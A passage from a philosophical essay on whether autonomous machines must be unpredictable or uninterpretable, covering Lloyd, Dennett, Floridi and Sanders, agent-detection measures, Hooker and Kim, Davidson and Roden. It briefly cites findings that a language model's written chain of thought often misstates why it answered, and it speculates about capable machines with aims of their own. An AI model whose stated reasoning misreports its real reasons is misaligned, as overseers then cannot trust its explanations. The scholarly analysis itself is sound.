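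Aaronson imagines a deterministic AI that passes the Turing test and breaks ties between roughly equal options using readings from motion sensors on a gerbil's box. If the gerbil's movements are uncertain in the Knightian sense, the AI and the gerbil together meet his condition for freedom, and unplugging the sensors takes the AI's freedom away. Aaronson considers this the most serious objection aimed specifically at his picture. He replies that the gerbil is really part of the AI's surroundings, because the AI would run exactly the same program without it, whereas a brain may have no separate part that supplies its uncertainty. This reply helps with brains, but it implies that unpredictability is not enough for freedom, since of two equally unpredictable systems, only the one that could not think without its source of uncertainty would qualify.

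The argument from copies also fails to show that anyone else made Alice's decision, though the copies may make it hard to say which of them is Alice. A predictor that amounts to a second Alice finds out what she will choose by weighing her reasons as she would, and its prediction is right because her own deliberation leads to that choice.

### Deciders that cannot predict themselves

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) argues that agents feel free because they cannot predict their own decisions. He models deciders as programs that answer yes-or-no questions. He includes human decision-making because brains obey the known laws of physics, which computers could in principle simulate.

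No general method can predict every decider's answer to every question. If one existed, we could number the deciders and the questions, then build a contrary decider that takes question k, predicts how decider k would answer it, and gives the opposite answer. For example, if decider 1 would say yes to question 1, the contrary decider says no. But the contrary decider is also one of the numbered deciders, so on the question with its own number it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

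Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders whose silence after T steps counts as a no. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), restating his argument, notes that a program can predict all of them by running each one until the deadline. But the program cannot always finish within T steps. If it could, the contrary decider would also meet the deadline, and the contradiction would return. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. Lloyd concludes that deciders generally have to deliberate to find out what they will decide, and that this would make people feel free even in a deterministic world.

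Lloyd's test for whether a person or machine would believe it has free will consists of four questions that it asks itself. Does it make decisions? Does it make them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate? Can it at least partly model its own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can it predict its own decisions? Anything that answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to have that belief. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. To Lloyd, a phone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it allocates memory and processor time to itself as well as to apps, and must run its algorithms to find out what it will decide. He admits that a very simple machine could cheat by giving the right four answers.

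Other people may still be able to predict the decider. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew exactly what he would order. Her prediction is a counterexample to Lloyd's claim that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. The theorem is about methods that work for every decider, and it doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular ones.

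Aaronson points out that even without a shortcut, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict what he will do. If telling Bob her prediction would make him change his mind, she can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he has acted. The opacity thesis is about what humans can know of a machine, so a limit on what the machine can know about itself does not support it.

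### How people react to perfect prediction

*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) reports three experiments on whether perfect prediction destroys the ordinary idea of free will. Most participants still attributed free will to a person whose every decision could be predicted, unless the predictors could also manipulate that person. The first experiment described predictions made by brain scanners, the second put more stress on the physical basis of the mind, and the third replaced the scanners with mindreaders.

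In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson give detailed figures for a scenario in which a woman called Jill wears a lightweight scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use the cap to predict everything she will think or decide before she is aware of it, including her occasional attempts to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. They are always right, but they cannot alter her brain activity. On election day they predict that she will vote for Green for governor, and she does.

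Of the 147 students who completed the survey, 122 passed the comprehension and attention checks. Among them, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed. In another version, which 166 people read, the neuroscientists could also change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When they did, about 80% said that she lacked free will. Even when the scientists left a decision alone, a smaller share, 74%, said she had free will. As in the zygote case, participants' judgments depended far more on whether other people controlled an action than on whether they foresaw it.

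But some participants may not have accepted that the predictions were perfect. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, reused the wording of the 2014 scenarios and analysed 102 people's answers. In the prediction version, 94% said Jill chose freely, and in the manipulation version nobody did. Of those who said she chose freely in the prediction version, 69% thought she could have voted differently even after the brain activity that led to her vote, and 84% thought she could have changed her mind after becoming aware of her decision. Rose and colleagues conclude that people read their own belief in undetermined choice into a story that rules it out.

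The word "could" makes this uncertain. People may have meant only that Jill would have voted differently if she had wanted to, which is compatible with perfect prediction. Still, some of the 94% were probably imagining a Jill who might have proved the scientists wrong, so the high figures overstate how comfortable people are with perfect prediction. People may also be less willing to attribute autonomy to a machine than to a human voter.

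### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that highly capable machines must be unpredictable in one respect. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So if a program plays better than any human, its programmers can't predict its exact moves without a machine's help. But the stronger they know the program to be, the more confident they can be that it will win, as with AlphaZero.

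Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, as being less sure of an agent's actions but surer of their outcome. The entry rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

Yudkowsky's argument connects unpredictability with ability, but a machine can have ability without goal autonomy. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they gave it the aim of winning. The unpredictability also depends on the observer, since running a second Deep Blue could reveal moves its programmers would have missed. If a very capable machine had aims of its own, people who knew those aims could often predict that it would achieve them. They would find it much harder to predict how, or what damage it might cause on the way.

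A move that nobody predicted may be easy to explain later. A chess commentator astonished by a sacrifice can often explain its purpose ten moves later. Conversely, a doctor may be able to predict what a program that reads scans will flag without knowing how the program works. So even if the foreseeability argument were sound, it would show only that autonomous machines are unpredictable. Showing that they must also be inexplicable would take another argument, and Wiener's worry that understanding might come too late is not one.

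### Measuring autonomy

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, propose measuring autonomy directly from a system's behaviour, using the quantity I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | E), where S is the system's state and E is the history of its environment. It measures how much an observer who already knows the environment's history learns about the system's next state from its present one.

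A light alternates between on and off every second, whatever happens around it. An observer who doesn't know whether it started on or off has a 50% chance of guessing its next state. Knowing its present state makes the guess certain, so the light scores one bit, the highest score possible for a system with two states. A light that follows a fair coin scores zero, because its present state doesn't help predict its next one. A light that copies a switch also scores zero, because an observer can already predict it from the switch's history. In a summary for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, Bertschinger reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

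The measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues suggest in a working paper that if the system controls its environment completely, an observer should leave the environment out. In that case the environment's history contains traces of the system's own past, so including it would deny the system credit for what it had done.

Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, proposed a similar measure called G-autonomy, which *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) develops further. An observer predicts the system's next value twice, once from the environment's past alone and once from the environment's past together with the system's own. The score compares the variance of the errors, which is the average squared error when the predictions are right on average:

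G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's past / error variance with it)

Suppose a system's next value is always 0.9 times its last value plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the environment has no effect on it. If an observer predicts the next value from the last one, the only error is the noise, so the error variance is 1. Without the last value, the observer's best guess is the average, and the error variance is the system's whole variance, V. Since V = 0.9²V + 1, V is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and the score is ln(5.26), about 1.66.

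| System, with noise of variance 1 | Error variance without its own past | Error variance with its own past | G-autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 0.9 of its last value | 5.26 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Keeps 0.99 of its last value | 50.25 | 1 | 3.92 |
| Pure noise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the environment's last value, plus noise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pure noise scores zero because its past doesn't help predict it. The noisy copy also scores zero, because its own past adds nothing to predictions made from the environment's past. A system scores highly when its own past makes it much more predictable. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) also reformulate the measure in their work on systems with many variables.

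This may explain some of the appeal of the foreseeability argument. Someone who watches only the surroundings of a high-scoring system will find it hard to predict, and may think that its unpredictability makes it autonomous. But someone who also knows the system's history will predict it much better, just as people can predict a close friend's choices better than a stranger's. The measures don't capture everything people mean by autonomy, since the blinking light gets the maximum score on Bertschinger and colleagues' measure without having any aims, and formal definitions of an agent require more. But they show that a system can, in a precise sense, determine its own behaviour, and that this can make it more predictable.

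### Responsibility for what nobody foresaw

Foresight also affects who is to blame when a machine does harm. Traditionally, people hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that neither can be responsible for what a learning machine does, because its rules can change while it operates and so they are in principle unable to predict its behavior. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

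One reply is that people can be responsible for harm without foreseeing its details. A dog owner can't say which visitor the dog will bite, or when, but knows that dogs bite and can put up a fence. A company that sells a learning machine is in a similar position if it knows that the machine will change after the sale and what kinds of harm might result. The reply is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. Even then, a law could make the company pay, though that is not quite the same as the company being to blame.

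Even if Matthias is right about the responsibility gap, it doesn't follow that the machine is autonomous in any sense beyond working unsupervised. There may be nobody to blame for an avalanche that nobody could have predicted, but the avalanche did not choose to fall. A dog that bites someone acts on its own initiative, even when its owner saw the bite coming and has to pay for the victim's treatment.

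## Whether explaining a machine's workings removes its agency

Some machines stop seeming to act for themselves once someone reads their code. The owner of a spam filter may think it has noticed what she dislikes, until a programmer shows her the line that adds one to a counter. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, described this kind of disenchantment in the 1960s. If reading the code removed the machine's agency, and not just the impression of it, no machine could be both fully explained and autonomous. The constitutive reading of the opacity thesis would then be right.

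### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004) come close to this view in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, where they hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which an observer studies it. They define a level as a finite, non-empty set of observables, each of which is a variable with a fixed range of values and a statement of the feature it stands for. In one of their examples, someone watching a chess game can see which column each piece is in but not which row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen at random. Adding the rows restores ordinary chess.

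In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders define an agent as something interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It can change state in response to a stimulus, change state without one, and change the rules by which it changes state. Even an alarm clock is autonomous in this sense. Floridi and Sanders use these conditions to argue that software can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

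Their most relevant example is a program that learns. To a customer who sees only how it interacts with its surroundings, it meets all three conditions and is an agent. To someone who can read the code, it is simply following rules, so it is not adaptable and not an agent.

Whether the spam filter counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. At the owner's level, the observables are the incoming messages, the folder each one lands in and the owner's clicks on a "spam" button. On Monday, a message containing the word "invoice" goes to the inbox. The owner marks it and two similar messages as spam. On Friday, a message identical to the first goes to the spam folder. The filter also empties that folder every night without anyone asking. At this level, the filter is an agent because it responds to input, acts unprompted and has changed its rule for invoices.

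The programmer's level adds one observable, a counter n. Each click adds 1 to n, and the filter sends invoices to the spam folder if n ≥ 3. Between Monday and Friday, n rose from 0 to 3. This changed the filter's state, which includes n, but not its rules, so the filter is not adaptable.

These verdicts are compatible because they are about different rules. The rule that picks a folder from the message alone changed, while the rule that picks a folder from the message and a count stayed the same. The programmer knows more than the owner, but the owner was right that the filter had started to treat the same message differently.

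Learning more about a system can also make it count as an agent. An observer who leaves out gravity and air resistance sees a pendulum that moves by itself but neither responds nor adapts. According to Floridi and Sanders, the pendulum becomes adaptive once the observer includes air resistance, and interactive once the whistling sound it makes is included too. If it still counts as autonomous at that level of detail, it is then an agent.

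### Objections to the three conditions

Few people would call a pendulum an agent, which suggests that the conditions are too weak. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacles meet them too. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, criticises both the conditions and the examples, and denies that any level of abstraction is natural. This is a problem for Floridi and Sanders, whose level for moral questions Lucas finds too artificial and too simple. It is at least as much a problem for anyone who thinks that reading the code shows what a machine really is, because the programmer's level would not be natural either.

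In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) object on behalf of the people a machine might harm. A designer, unlike a user, can always examine the machine at the lower level of abstraction. They ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, and they imagine a program controlled by a table. If the program cannot modify the table, they argue, the designer can see that it differs from a human being. Such a program is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for it. Even if the program can modify the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, the designer still has a strong moral responsibility.

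The objection is probably right about responsibility, since a company should not escape blame by describing its product only as customers see it. But an officer can be responsible for what soldiers do while the soldiers remain agents. People can also have access to a machine's lower-level workings without understanding them, as when they print out a neural network's weights. If a fixed table rules out moral agency, it does so whether or not anyone understands the table, so the objection does not imply that being incomprehensible gives a machine agency.

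A further problem with judging whether a system can adapt only at the most detailed level is that this would rule out human learning. The cells in a woman's brain obey the same laws of physics before and after she learns to swim, yet she has adapted.

So agency may be relative to a level of description without being an illusion. Floridi and Sanders describe a traffic light by its colour (red, amber or green) at one level and by its wavelength at a finer one. The light is still red after an engineer measures its wavelength. By contrast, a straight stick can look bent in water, but taking it out shows that it was never bent. Reading code can expose similar mistakes. An owner who thought the filter resented invoices would have to give up that belief, but she could still say that it had learned to block them.

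### The intentional stance

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the best-known account of how two descriptions of one machine can both be true. It describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. A player who takes the physical stance traces the effects of energy through the circuits. From the design stance, the player follows the program and assumes every part works as it should. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as rational, attributes information and goals to it, and works out the best move.

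For Dennett, something is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. A computer's opponent can use the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance and its repairman the physical stance without contradicting one another. The opponent's prediction does not depend on whether the computer really has beliefs. As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object qualifies as an intentional system if people can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally.

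Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the program, and that the intentional stance is useful when the other stances are impractical. This may seem to favour the opacity thesis, but on his account a computer would still be an intentional system if its designers could calculate every move. Although they would no longer need the intentional stance, it would predict the moves as well as it did before.

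In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter test, which depends less on what people find convenient. An explanation by aims has to unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and what these have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat closes its switch through the same mechanism every time, so its supposed desire for warmth unifies nothing further. Someone who knew every mechanism in the animal would still find that a single aim unified its behaviour.

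Some philosophers deny that the stances are compatible. Williamson's *Mechanism and Rationality* defends explanatory incompatibilism, the view that mechanistic explanations and explanations by beliefs and desires exclude each other. If the circuits account for every move, there seems to be nothing left for the aim of winning to explain. One reply is that the aim makes a difference, because the same computer would play other moves if its aim were to lose. An incompatibilist can answer that changing the aim requires changing something in the circuits. But changing the temperature of a gas also requires changing how its molecules move, and the temperature still explains why a balloon swells in the sun.

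Incompatibilism also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use it only against machines, because it applies to people too. A complete neuroscience would show that a close friend never acted for reasons, and had seemed to be an agent only because neuroscientists did not yet fully understand the brain.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device, by how its outputs depend on its inputs, or as an agent, by a goal it pursues. The observer starts with a 50% probability for each description, then uses Bayes' rule to favour whichever made the observed behaviour more likely.

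Suppose a robot passes through ten junctions in a maze, each with four exits. The junctions have walls of five colours, and each colour appears twice. The maze contains four lamps, and the robot takes the shortest route to one of them. An observer compares two descriptions:

- **Goal-seeking:** the robot is heading for one of the four lamps, each equally likely, and takes the best exit 90% of the time.
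- **Mechanical:** the robot has a table that assigns an exit to each wall colour, and follows it 90% of the time. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible tables, all equally likely.

Suppose also that the path perfectly fits one lamp and one table. Ignoring the small chance that it came from another lamp or table through a series of slips, the probabilities are:

P(path | goal-seeking) = 1/4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.087

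P(path | mechanical) = 1/1,024 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.00034

The path is 256 times as likely under the goal-seeking description, so the observer should be about 99.6% sure that the robot is an agent. The mechanical description fits the path just as well, but the observer would have needed more luck to guess it.

Orseau and colleagues ran a more complex version of this test, using a triangle that moves around a grid where coloured balloons are its possible goals. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

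| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of e⁶·⁸⁵, or about 944 to 1, in favour of an agent. The random mover is the hardest to predict under either description, but its unpredictability doesn't make it look any more like an agent.

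If the robot's owner opens it up and finds the table, the odds that the robot is an agent depend on how the observer sets the starting probabilities. One method that Orseau and colleagues discuss gives a description ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The table takes 10 bits, two for each colour, and the choice of lamp takes 2, so the odds are still 2⁸ = 256 to 1 for an agent, whether or not anyone has read the table. But Orseau and colleagues also allow starting probabilities that depend on the observer's background knowledge. An owner who has read the table no longer has to guess which of the 1,024 possible tables it is, so the odds become 4 to 1 for a device.

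On this second method, explaining how something works can remove the reason for calling it an agent. Orseau and colleagues notice something similar in the triangle that turns at walls. People may want to say that the triangle is avoiding the walls, but once they have a simple rule for when it turns, it "seems to lose its agency aspect". Orseau and colleagues expect a different result for AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but saying that it wants to win takes a few words.

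The owner might instead have found a map of the maze and a procedure for planning routes to the lamp inside the robot. Reading that code would confirm that the robot was seeking the lamp. So the content of the explanation matters, not just whether someone has one.

### Agents that would adapt

Moving the lamp is a simple way to tell the planner from the table. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build their definition on tests of this kind. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. They complain that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might count a rock as an agent because it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, even though the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

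Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, the chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. If it keeps going right, it was not going right to get the cheese.

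Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is usually true of a program trained by trial and error and then frozen. A present-day language model is a less clear case, because its weights may be fixed but its plans still change when a user tells it that a tool now works differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition, called "functional agency", and observes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

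MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how much better an aim predicts behaviour than chance does. If a mouse has two options and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure depends only on whether the result could be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

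The score depends on which variables the researchers include. A system may look aimless if its aim concerns something they have not measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithms could one day show which variables its aims concern, in a way that holds up in new situations. A mechanistic explanation would then reveal agency that observers had missed.

### Choosing a frame

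Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices made by the observer. They take an agent to have a boundary, to be the source of its actions, to have a goal and to adapt its behaviour to that goal, and they argue that judging each property requires a prior decision. A thermostat's boundary might or might not include the heater. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that their method finds agents only relative to a choice of variables.

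Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof yet, that these choices are arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because they also suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each one predicts or explains, and assigning the rock a goal doesn't help them predict anything they couldn't already predict from its weight and shape. Agency can also depend on a frame and still be real, just as it is a fact about a train passenger that she is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track.

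### Which definitions conflict with the constitutive reading

A definition conflicts with the constitutive reading if a machine that people fully understood could meet it. Kenton and colleagues' definition conflicts most directly, since they think researchers can sometimes identify an agent from a system's architecture. MacDermott and colleagues' score also conflicts, because it does not fall when someone learns how the mouse's brain works. Dennett's account conflicts too, as long as predicting behavior from aims still counts as useful to people who can predict it another way. Abel and colleagues' frames include a boundary and a standard for goals, but nothing about what the observer doesn't know. Someone who understood a thermostat perfectly would still have to choose a frame.

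Orseau and colleagues' test conflicts with the constitutive reading when description length sets the starting probabilities. When the observer's knowledge sets them, the test comes closer to supporting that reading, but then the same robot is probably an agent to a visitor and probably a device to its owner. Floridi and Sanders's account comes closest to supporting it, but a programmer who has read the spam filter's code can still study the filter at the owner's level, where it meets all three conditions. Nothing in the account gives the programmer's level priority, though a defender of the constitutive reading could insist that only that level counts.

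The defender could better reply that these definitions cover agency, not goal autonomy. A robot that plans a route to a lamp because its maker told it to is an agent by most of these definitions, but its aim is not its own. Kenton and colleagues point out that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The defender might therefore accept that people can fully explain some agents, but hold that they could never fully explain one with aims of its own. This needs a separate argument, because people can explain where an aim came from and it can still be the agent's own, as with the nurse who followed her mother into the job.

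## Whether autonomy requires reasons that others can follow

If an aim can be an agent's own even when people can explain its origin, something other than mystery must make it the agent's own. A long tradition in philosophy holds that the agent's reasons do this. On that view, an autonomous machine would have to be intelligible.

The view that autonomy requires reasons others can follow goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 described autonomy as self-legislation. A will is autonomous, he thought, when it gives itself the law it acts on. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because cheating would lose him customers is governed by his desire for money, and Kant called this heteronomy, or rule by something else. If the shopkeeper instead charges fair prices because he could accept everyone's acting on the same rule, he follows a law that his own reason gives him. An autonomous will is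 therefore not free to do whatever it likes. Kant also thought reason was the same for everybody, so anyone else who thinks the matter through can follow the laws such a will gives itself.

### Hooker and Kim's argument

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply this tradition to machines. They think AI researchers have confused autonomy with independence, so that a care robot that microwaved its owner's cat for dinner would count as autonomous because nobody told it to. They compare this to a child who answers that 2 + 2 is 5 and defends the answer as his autonomous choice. Their own argument has four steps:

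1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. So no autonomous action is unethical.

Hooker and Kim count behaviour as action if it has, at least potentially, both an explanation by a mechanism, such as neurons or circuits, and an explanation by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only a mechanistic explanation. So does a mosquito's bite, because it isn't reasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and drew a conclusion. But a man who holds his breath to stop his hiccups does it for a reason, even if the remedy is useless and a neuroscientist could trace every cause of what he does. A mechanistic explanation is therefore compatible with agency but not sufficient for it.

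The second step is hard to dispute. Someone who says she took the bus because she wanted to avoid buses hasn't explained anything.

The third step concerns ethics. Hooker and Kim argue that if certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they must justify it for any agent to whom they apply. A person who lies whenever it is convenient therefore adopts this as a policy for everyone. If everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless, so the liar's reasons undermine themselves. This test doesn't forbid every lie. When office workers told the police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was, their purpose was to avoid giving the family away. They could still achieve that even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

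Hooker and Kim conclude that "transparency and explainability" are essential to an autonomous machine, because it must be able to give a coherent reason for everything it does, and that reason must be the real one. They imagine a self-driving ambulance with a list of narrow rules, each requiring it to use its siren for a non-emergency trip between two particular places at a particular hour. Each rule looks harmless, because other drivers would hardly notice if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason behind all the rules is that sirens make trips faster, and if ambulances always used sirens for that reason, drivers would learn to ignore them.

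This requirement is hard for a language model to meet. The model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, but that may not be why it acted. Chalmers notes experiments suggesting that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, often misstates why it answered as it did. A network's raw output doesn't qualify either, according to Hooker and Kim, who class it as a cause of a robot's behaviour and not a reason for it.

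The third step is the weakest. A con artist's reasons seem to explain his lies. He wanted the money, and he knew that people trust a well-dressed man. He doesn't need everyone to lie, and he wouldn't want them to. Hooker and Kim accept that unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency, but then it is hard to see why anyone should blame the con artist for lying, since we don't blame people for involuntary acts such as hiccupping.

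Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, gives a more general reason to doubt this argument, which philosophers would call constitutivist because it derives norms from what agency is. Walden argues that agency, like art, is an essentially contested kind, and that this undermines the traditional versions of constitutivism but leaves room for a different one. If people can go on disagreeing about what counts as agency, nobody can use its definition to settle how a machine must behave.

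The first two steps alone, however, conflict with the opacity thesis. If acting autonomously means acting on coherent reasons that explain the action, an autonomous machine cannot be uninterpretable, even if it acts immorally. Its mechanism can still be inexplicable, because the machine has to supply its reasons, not an explanation of its weights. But the two steps don't establish that humans could follow those reasons, since a machine might have a coherent reason that takes a million pages to state.

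### Davidson on thought and interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had an argument that might close this gap. He held that a creature has thoughts only if an interpreter could work out what they are. His model was radical interpretation, in which someone tries to understand a speaker without a dictionary and without knowing what the speaker believes. This is difficult because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Suppose a woman looks out of a window and says "Es regnet". An interpreter who knew either what the words mean or that she believed it was raining could work out the other, but a radical interpreter starts without knowing either.

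Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. If it is usually raining when the woman says "Es regnet", the interpreter takes her to believe that it is raining, translates her words to match, and checks both against what else she says and does, such as picking up an umbrella.

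The method allows for individual mistakes, but Davidson thought it could never show that a speaker was wrong about nearly everything. If nearly everything a speaker seemed to believe about clouds were false, the interpreter should conclude that the beliefs were about something else. Davidson therefore considered charity compulsory. On his view, a creature whose behaviour no interpreter could see as largely reasonable would have no beliefs.

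Davidson also argued that thought requires language. As Roden explains in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Davidson held that to believe something is to hold it true, so a creature with beliefs needs some grasp that it could be mistaken, and therefore a concept of belief. It can have that concept only if it can attribute true and false beliefs to others, which requires a shared language. Davidson pointed out that people can say little about the detailed thoughts of animals that don't speak. A dog may know that its master is home, but even if its master is the president of the bank, nobody knows how to decide whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home.

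The step from having beliefs to having a concept of belief is doubtful. A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a car, finds a stranger there and slinks away seems to have been wrong about something, even if it has no concept of error. The language requirement doesn't rule out language models, though. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers applying radical interpretation to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. It concludes that all viable theories that define belief by interpretation imply that these agents have beliefs and desires. On such theories, people can find out what an agent believes from what it says and does, even if they don't understand its network.

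If Davidson is right, a machine cannot have aims of its own that no interpreter could discover. But Roden objects that "interpretable in principle" is ill-defined unless we specify the interpreter. For example, a dog can't understand why its owner is filling in a tax return, but that doesn't mean the owner has no aims.

### Disconnection and the hyperplastic agent

The philosopher David Roden argues that there could be agents that humans could not interpret. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) starts from the Wide Human, the system of humans and technology that depend on each other, which includes toothbrushes and pet pigs. According to his disconnection thesis, something is posthuman if it acts outside this system but originated there or has ancestors that did. It can then acquire purposes that humans did not set, and Roden calls such things feral. A discarded phone is also out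 of human use, but it is not posthuman, because it doesn't act.

Disconnection is close to goal autonomy, and so far it implies nothing about whether humans can understand the system. A runaway robot that mined its own metal and made its own spare parts would be disconnected even if its designers understood every line of its code.

Roden wants an account of agency that, unlike Kant's, doesn't require human-like reasons. He proposes functional autonomy, a self-maintaining system's capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Functional autonomy comes in degrees. For example, arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a new skill increases it.

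The extreme case of this capacity is Roden's hyperplastic agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its ability to make more changes. His *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* gives the example of such an agent that dislikes the memories it associates with the taste of milk. A human might need hours of therapy to get rid of the association, but the hyperplastic agent finds the pathways that link milk to those memories and disconnects them.

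Roden's argument that humans could not interpret such an agent takes its main premise from Davidson, who thought that every mental event is also a physical event but that no strict laws connect the two kinds of description. Davidson's reason was that an interpreter may always have to revise the beliefs attributed to someone as more of that person's behaviour comes to light, so no fixed table could pair brain states with beliefs. Roden's argument then goes roughly as follows:

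1. Nobody can reliably infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its physical state.
2. A hyperplastic agent can change any of its physical states.
3. So it cannot tell what it will believe or want after a change, and it may lose any belief regardless of the evidence.
4. So talk of beliefs and desires is useless for predicting the agent, both to the agent itself and to everyone else.
5. Radical interpretation relies on charity, which depends on such talk, so humans could not interpret the agent.

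Ordinary people don't need strict laws because their brains change little from week to week. They can rely on rough generalisations, for example that people keep a belief until they find evidence against it. In Roden's view, a hyperplastic agent can't rely even on these, because its next change to itself may break any earlier pattern.

### From useless to uninterpretable

The first premise is hard to reconcile with Roden's own example. To remove the unpleasant memories on purpose, the agent has to know which pathways are responsible for them and how disconnecting those pathways will change its feelings about milk. An agent that knows this can infer something mental from something physical. Davidson denied only that there are strict laws linking the two, and the agent could rely on rough but dependable generalizations about its own wiring.

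Work on language models gives some idea of what such a guide might be like. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers found the layer that mattered most when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted it so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer with the Eiffel Tower. So people can already change a network physically and partly foresee how this will affect something like its beliefs. Roden would expect such failures, but the technique is immature, and its failures don't show that a better one is impossible.

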